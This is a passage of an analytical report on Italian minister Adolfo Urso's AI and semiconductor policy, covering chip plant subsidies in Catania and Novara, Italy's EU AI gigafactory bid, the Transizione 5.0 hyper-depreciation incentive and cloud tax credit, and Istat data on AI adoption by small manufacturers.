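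Public money will cover €4 billion of the €9.7 billion, again about 41%. That is between €1.6 million and €2 million per job counting only the new jobs in Catania, or about €330,000 counting only the 12,000 existing jobs that the agreement protects. Neither figure is quite fair, since the money is meant both to create jobs and to protect existing ones.

The source of the €4 billion is less clear. Under the 2024 plans, Silicon Box and Catania would have used about €3.3 billion of a roughly €4 billion fund. ST's two sites now need €4 billion between them, and Silicon Box still needs its €1.3 billion, so the government will have to find money elsewhere. LiveSicilia reports that part of ST's share will come from the Chips Act. According to il Giornale, some of the spending at Agrate also depends on Chips Act support and on the market, so the €9.7 billion is partly conditional.

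Urso has a reasonable case that Italy is attracting chip investment, but he tends to inflate it. In September 2026, according to Radiocor's *Chip*, he called Novara and Catania the two most significant innovation investments in microelectronics that Brussels had approved under the Chips Act. They can't be the two largest, because his own ministry described Catania in 2024 as the second-largest, and Novara is smaller. The EU aims to double its share of the world chip market to at least 20% by 2030, but Novara should reach full capacity in 2033, and ST's plan runs to 2034.

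### Would any of these plants make AI chips?

The chips ST makes in Catania manage power, and their main customers are carmakers and energy companies. AI data centres also need a lot of power electronics, and LiveSicilia reports that this demand has helped ST's revenue to recover. ST may therefore profit from AI, but Catania doesn't make the processors an Italian company would need to train or run a model.

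Chips-IT does research, and SiPearl's centre in Bologna designs chips for supercomputers and AI. The centre's work is closer to what Urso wants, but another company still has to manufacture the chips.

Silicon Box's Novara plant is intended for advanced packaging, a necessary step in making leading AI processors, which combine computing dies with stacks of memory in one package. The ministry's fact sheet describes the company's technology as suitable "also for AI chips", and the Commission mentions AI, data centres and supercomputers among the uses. But when the Commission approved the aid, its vice-president Teresa Ribera named telecommunications, cars and consumer electronics as the sectors that would benefit, according to Evertiq's *EU approves €1.3B support for Italian semiconductor plant*. The official announcements name no AI chip company that has agreed to send its chiplets to Novara.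 The plant could assemble AI processors if it finds such customers, but it could also fill its lines with chips for cars and phones.

### Does a Singaporean plant make Europe more autonomous?

Radiocor's *Silicon Box*, published on 9 November 2026, quoted Urso in its headline as saying that the Novara site would increase "our strategic autonomy" in chips. He used the same phrase about ST three weeks later. Greco's *Silicon Box, the agreement for the project with 1.3 billion in aid* reported that, when he signed the development agreement, Urso said it would strengthen Italy's technological and industrial sovereignty and make the European supply chain more solid. At the Novara presentation he said microelectronics was decisive for the competitiveness and security of Italian industry. In 2024 he had cited "recent global upheavals" as proof that Europe needed a more resilient supply.

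This argument has some merit. Europe has no comparable plant, so a European chip designer that wants this kind of packaging has to go outside Europe. A factory in Novara is subject to EU law, whoever owns it. In a declared supply crisis, the Chips Act lets the Commission require plants with Open EU Foundry status to put orders for critical sectors first. Franco Bernabè says sovereignty means being able to change suppliers, and by that test one more supplier on European soil is a gain.

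The plant's weak point is its supply of dies. Silicon Box's chief executive, Byung Joon Han, says that Novara will complete the whole cycle of chip production in Europe. That may become true for some car or industrial chips, which European factories can make, but not for the most advanced AI processors, whose dies come mostly from Taiwan. For those processors, Novara would bring only the last stage, packaging, to Europe. Europe would still depend on Taiwan's factories for the dies, and if those factories stopped, Novara would have none of these dies to package.

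Ownership also matters, though less than it might seem. Silicon Box developed its technology in Singapore and is copying its existing plant there for Novara. The company will decide on later investment and, in normal times, on which customers come first, and Italy has little influence over it. Aid conditions can bind the company for a period, but they can't make it bring its next generation of technology to Novara. But Singapore is a friendly country, and Urso has never said that sovereignty requires Italian owners.

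ST's project is stronger on this measure, because Italy and France are both shareholders in the company and its new Catania plant is to make silicon carbide devices through an integrated process. But the plant is less closely linked to AI than the packaging project. Urso's two main chip projects therefore offer Italy fairly strong autonomy in power chips and partial autonomy in packaging, but neither ends its reliance on foreign AI processors.

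### The AI gigafactory

Urso's largest ambition in computing is an AI gigafactory in the area between Genoa, Milan and Turin. AI gigafactory is the EU's name for a very large computing centre where companies and researchers could train and run AI models. It would add to the commercial data centres that the government is already encouraging. Radiocor reported that in June 2026 he told a conference that Lombardy alone had at least €25 billion of data centre projects and that Italy, which has no working nuclear plant, would have to power them with nuclear energy.

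The EU opened the competition for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026 (Bonini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dall'UE gara per 7 Gigafactory*). The usual estimate for all seven is €30 billion, an average of just over €4 billion each. But Digitalic's *Gigafactory AI, l'Europa apre il bando da 30 miliardi* (2026) points out that more than €20 billion of this is private investment that the EU only expects, and that part of the public share depends on the next EU budget. Italy wants one of the larger sites, which would probably cost more than the average, but the government has not published an estimate.

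Urso announced Italy's gigafactory bid before the call had opened. On 13 June he said a consortium coordinated by AI4I in Turin would apply "in these hours". Five days later he told a reporter that Italy might settle its application in the coming weeks. OlbiaNotizie's *AI, Urso* report named Eni and the defence group Leonardo as the expected main partners and CINECA as joint coordinator. Radiocor reported him saying on 2 August that Italy had applied for one of ten gigafactories, although the call was for seven. On 13 August he said, "We have put forward an Italian public-private consortium", and expected the EU to choose the winners in January (Radiocor's *Ue*).

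Yet on 1 October Undersecretary Alessio Butti said that the government was still working on the proposal and that Genoa was well qualified to take part (Torino Oggi's *Butti* (2026)). A few days later Zapponini (2026), in *Ecco perché la Gigafactory italiana per l'AI*, reported that the economy ministry had yet to set up the consortium. By then the heads of Eni, Enel, Leonardo, Saipem, Snam and Terna, all partly state-owned, had met at the prime minister's office. The rivals included Germany and a joint bid by Spain and Portugal. Urso may have meant in August that Italy had declared its interest, since there was no formal bid yet.

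Francesco Boccia, a senator from the opposition Democratic Party, called for national unity behind the bid but said a gigafactory would not be enough. He also wants a publicly controlled national AI centre to turn the computing power into research, patents and companies.

The original deadline for applications was 12 November. According to Zapponini, Italy had to send its papers to Brussels by 3 December. A search in early December found no announcement that the consortium had sent them.

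The government also hasn't said whose processors the gigafactory would use. They would most likely come from American designers such as Nvidia, which has most of its AI chips made in Taiwan. Italy would control the building, the electricity and access to the machines, and could keep sensitive data there under European law. But in practice it would need American permission to replace or expand the hardware, because the US already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to some countries. Silicon Box's plant in Novara will not be ready in time to help. The EU wants the first gigafactories running within 18 months of the award, which would be mid-2028 if it decides in January. That is about two years before Silicon Box is likely to package anything in Novara.

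## How does he want manufacturers to adopt AI, and are they doing so?

Chip plants and computing centres will do little for Italy if its manufacturers, most of which are small, don't adopt AI. Urso wants to encourage them to do so through tax incentives, a voucher and a research institute in Turin. Italian companies use AI far more than they did in 2024, but there is little evidence that his incentives caused the increase.

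### Why he cares about small factories

In May 2024, Urso urged the Senate to get AI into Italy's industries. He called the EU's AI Act a watershed and said that, with the rules largely settled, governments should turn to spreading the technology among companies. He added that Italian products must combine "identity and innovation". A furniture maker, for example, could use AI to plan production or spot defects without changing the design and craftsmanship it sells.

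Urso took his concern about small companies being left behind to the G7, which Italy chaired in 2024. The G7 industry ministers met in Verona and Trento that March, for the first time in seven years. According to the Senato della Repubblica record, he said they had begun joint work on how to spread AI among SMEs. A report followed at their second meeting, in Rome on 10 October.

That month he listed the obstacles for small companies in an interview with the magazine of CDO, a business association (*Adolfo Urso a tutto campo*, 2024). He said they struggle with the cost of software, hardware and consultants, lack technical skills and know too little about what AI can do. They also have trouble getting data and resist change. He said the G7 report showed a need for public and private investment, research and training. Most of the money he has since offered companies helps only with cost.

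### The first Transizione 5.0

Under Transizione 4.0, companies got tax credits for connected machines and industrial software. Transizione 5.0, which started in 2024 with money from the recovery plan, also required the investment to cut energy use by at least 3% across the production site or 5% in the process concerned. Urso described it to CDO as the first plan in Europe to combine the digital and energy transitions.

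The combination made the plan hard to use. Companies had to document their energy savings, and an AI system that improved quality without saving energy did not qualify by itself. In October 2024 Urso said the plan was fully operational and gathering speed, but he had already agreed with Confindustria to raise the rates and simplify the procedures.

Demand still fell well short of the €6.3 billion planned, and in autumn 2025 the government cut the budget to €2.5 billion. Applications then exceeded the new budget. Barbieri (2025) reported that by late November the ministry had announced that the money had run out. Companies could still apply until the end of the year, but would join a waiting list and get help only if the government found more money.

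At the end of October 2026, Urso signed a decree for companies the plan had left out. It provides €197.7 million in grants (€57.7 million for 2026, €80 million for 2027 and €60 million for 2028), according to TG Toscana's *Urso firma un decreto per concedere 198 milioni alle imprese* (2026). No company can get more than the old plan would have given it, and if the money falls short, the ministry will reduce every grant proportionally. Companies must still request payment under rules that the ministry has yet to issue. Some will wait until 2028 for the last of their aid on investments they made under a plan that closed in 2025. Incentives only change the decisions of companies that believe they will receive the money, and this episode gave small firms a reason to doubt it.

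### How the 2026 incentive works

The budget law for 2026 replaced the 4.0 and 5.0 tax credits with hyper-depreciation (*iperammortamento*), as Infotre's *Iperammortamento 2026* (2026) explains. The ministry kept the name Transizione 5.0. The new version opened on 12 June 2026 with €9.8 billion for investments made from 1 January 2026 to 30 September 2028, according to Radiocor's *Imprese*. Saving energy is one of its aims but no longer a condition for all the aid.

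A company that buys a machine normally deducts the cost from its taxable profits over several years. Hyper-depreciation lets it deduct more than it paid. The law raises the deductible cost by 180% for the first €2.5 million of investment, by 100% for the part between €2.5 million and €10 million, and by 50% for the part between €10 million and €20 million.

Suppose a company pays €100,000 for a camera system that uses AI to find defects:

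- Without the incentive, it deducts €100,000. At Italy's standard corporate tax rate of 24%, that saves it €24,000.
- With the incentive, it deducts €280,000 and saves €67,200.
- The incentive is therefore worth the difference, €43,200, or about 43% of the price. If the company writes off the system evenly over five years, it gains €8,640 a year.

That is generous to profitable, established manufacturers, but a company needs taxable profits to benefit, so weaker ones may have to wait years. The old tax credits also helped companies with little or no profit, which could use the credits against other taxes and social security contributions.

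Parliament's independent budget office, UPB (2025), found that the new company incentives reduced the cost of capital more than earlier measures had. It also calculated that companies and the self-employed would contribute a net €7.4 billion to the 2026 budget as a whole over three years.

### Which AI qualifies

In July 2026, sources at MIMIT responded to criticism from the opposition senator Matteo Renzi by setting out what companies could buy. Radiocor reported that the list of eligible software names AI explicitly for the first time. The list covers machine learning, generative AI, language models, predictive maintenance and digital twins (computer simulations of a machine or plant). The list of eligible equipment has a new category for computing hardware, including servers with graphics processors for training and running AI models.

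The incentive excludes software as a service, which customers rent and use over the internet. The MIMIT sources called this the only relevant criticism of the incentive, and said the economy ministry had chosen to exclude it. The exclusion has some technical logic, because a company depreciates assets it owns, and it only rents this software.

The exclusion matters a great deal for small companies, though, because suppliers sell much of their AI software by subscription, and a machine shop with 40 employees is far more likely to rent a tool than to buy a server to run models. The 2026 plan therefore gives the most help with the kind of AI spending that suits larger companies. Urso seems to agree that this was a mistake. According to Radiocor's *Manovra* report of 26 October 2026, he told industrialists in Verona that he would have liked to include the cloud already, but it was "not only one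 ministry's decision".

### The 25,000 projects

On 19 October 2026 Urso told Turin's industrialists that Transizione 5.0 had already drawn more than 25,000 projects worth €7.3 billion, an average of about €290,000 each (Radiocor's *Manovra*). He was presumably counting the 2026 version, which had been open for four months. If all €7.3 billion qualified for the top rate, the state would forgo about €3.2 billion in tax, a third of the money available until 2028. Companies clearly want the incentive. Angelo Camilli, a vice-president of Confindustria, said it had "worked very well" (Radiocor's *Manovra*, 28 October).

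But Urso did not say how much of the €7.3 billion was for AI. The plan also supports ordinary digital machinery and solar panels for a factory's own use, so the AI share could be small. He also did not say how many of the projects companies had finished, or how many they would have carried out without the incentives. MIMIT could presumably work out the AI share, since the law lists AI software and computing hardware in categories of their own. Until it publishes that breakdown, the figure is evidence of demand for investment incentives but almost no evidence of AI adoption.

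### What he promised for 2027

In August 2026, Urso told the Rimini Meeting, an annual Catholic gathering, that a "company decree" to cut red tape and invest in AI would come in October (Secolo d'Italia's *Urso al Meeting di Rimini rilancia* (2026)). In late October, il Giornale asked him whether the decree would be included in the budget. He listed aims for the budget, including AI in SMEs, but gave no new date for the decree.

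He also promised that month that SMEs would get a voucher for using AI, that the incentives would cover the cloud, and that Transizione 5.0 would become "structural", with funding beyond 2028. The government kept the promise on the cloud, though on a small scale, in the bill it sent to parliament on 30 October.

*Credito d'imposta cloud 2027* (2026) describes a separate tax credit for cloud services that the bill creates while leaving hyper-depreciation unchanged. Companies could recover up to 30% of what they spend on certain cloud subscriptions from 2027 to 2029. The credit covers production management, AI and cybersecurity software, but not general office software such as email. A company that spends €20,000 a year could get €6,000 back, even if it makes no profit, because the credit reduces other taxes and contributions it owes.

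The credit's weakness is its budget of €30 million a year. At the full 30% rate, that supports €100 million of spending, or 5,000 companies spending €20,000 each. Over three years the credit would cost €90 million, less than 1% of the €9.8 billion for Transizione 5.0. Later decrees will settle which products qualify, so it is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot will. The article mentions no preference for European suppliers, so the credit could also help companies rent American AI.

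**Extension to 2029.** On 19 October Urso said "we will make Transizione 5.0 structural". Nine days later Maurizio Leo, the deputy economy minister, was less enthusiastic when answering the same question, saying that the previous budget already covered hyper-depreciation until 2028 and that the government was adding the software credit (Radiocor's *Manovra*). On 19 November Confindustria's president, Emanuele Orsini, was still asking for funding for 2029 (Radiocor's *Ddl bilancio*).

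The next day Urso said only that he hoped there could be a budget line for 2029 and that parliament would approve the cloud credit (Radiocor's *Ddl bilancio*). The money for 2029 was evidently not in the bill, but Urso may still get it. A year earlier Confindustria (2026) had complained that the original budget bill did not make hyper-depreciation a multi-year measure, but the final law kept it in place until September 2028.

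**AI voucher.** Urso did not mention the AI voucher in those remarks on 20 November. In early December it was unclear whether the bill contained one, and he had never given an amount. Italpress' *Pmi, un voucher per la trasformazione digitale* (2026) describes a voucher from MIMIT and Invitalia for SMEs' digital transformation. That voucher was already public in October, so it is probably not the one he promised for the new budget.

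Parliament could still change all of this. On 3 December a committee of the lower house began work on about 700 amendments, according to Sky TG24's *Manovra 2027, al via esame emendamenti. Più fondi per cybersicurezza* (2026). The government had until 10 December to propose its own, and the committee aimed to send the bill to the full chamber on 18 December.

### The institute in Turin

AI4I, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry, is supposed to turn research into tools that companies can use. It has 14 research and engineering units, and its international calls for researchers drew almost 500 applications, according to Minniti (2026), in *Il ministro Urso a Torino per l'IA*. Urso visited in October 2026 and called the institute "already a success story". He described it as a hub where SMEs can find solutions to their production problems with help from companies that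 specialise in industrial AI.

The applications suggest that AI4I can attract scientists, an achievement for an institute only two years old, but they don't show that it has helped manufacturers. To judge that, one would want to know how many SMEs have worked with it and how many of the resulting systems are running in factories, but Urso gave neither number.

His plans for AI4I's role in the voucher scheme are also vague. In Turin he said the foundation would be the scheme's "main instrument". A week later in Verona he said SMEs could spend the voucher where they needed to. The two statements are compatible if AI4I approves suppliers or helps companies find them. But if it does the technical work itself, 14 units could serve only a tiny fraction of Italy's SMEs.

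### How many companies use AI?

Istat, Italy's statistics office, asks companies with at least ten workers about AI every year, as part of a survey that Eurostat coordinates across the EU. These are the shares that said they used at least one AI technology:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, all companies surveyed | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Italy, 10–249 workers | 7.7% | 15.7% |
| Italy, 250 or more workers | 32.5% | 53.1% |
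| EU average | 13.5% | 20.0% |

Istat released the 2025 results in December of that year, so those for 2026 are probably not far off.

The share of Italian companies using AI doubled in a year, and the gap with the EU average narrowed from 5.3 percentage points to 3.6. But the gap between large companies and SMEs widened from about 25 points to 37, even though the share doubled among SMEs and rose by a little under two thirds among large companies. More than half of large companies now use AI, while fewer than one in six SMEs do, which is the kind of gap Urso warned about in 2024.

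The survey counts a company as using AI if it has just one of the listed technologies, which include software that analyses or generates text, recognises speech or images, or controls robots. A company where the sales office drafts emails with a chatbot therefore counts the same as one that has rebuilt its production line around AI. The figures also include services, and leave out companies with fewer than ten workers, which are the great majority in Italy. This makes them a poor measure of AI use in production, which is Urso's real aim.

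The 2025 survey results also cannot show that his incentives worked. Companies answered before hyper-depreciation existed, and the earlier Transizione 5.0 required energy savings that a chatbot does not deliver. AI use also rose by 6.5 points across the EU, where most companies had no access to Italian incentives. A more likely cause is that generative AI became good, cheap and easy to rent, and the 2026 plan excludes rented software. To measure the effect of the incentives, researchers would have to link tax records to the survey answers and compare companies that claimed the aid with similar ones that did not.

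### What holds small companies back

In Istat's survey, companies that considered AI and decided against it most often blamed a lack of skills. Confindustria emphasises companies' size and finances. In September 2026 Camilli said Italian companies are held back because they are too small, have too little capital of their own, struggle to raise more and face uncertain rules (Radiocor's *Manovra*). Orsini wants small firms to merge, to raise productivity and because many have no obvious successor to the owner (Radiocor's *Manovra*, 19 October). Neither was talking about AI in particular, and Confindustria's members stand to gain from the incentives it asks for.

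Still, the point about size applies to AI. A company with 200 employees can hire someone to collect its production data and keep an AI system running, but one with 15 usually can't. Urso has taken up the idea and wants the budget to encourage mergers, though these take years and many family owners don't want them.

Hyper-depreciation makes a system cheaper but doesn't provide anyone to run it. For the smallest firms, a voucher for technical help would probably do more than a larger tax deduction, but Urso has not said whether his voucher would cover such help.
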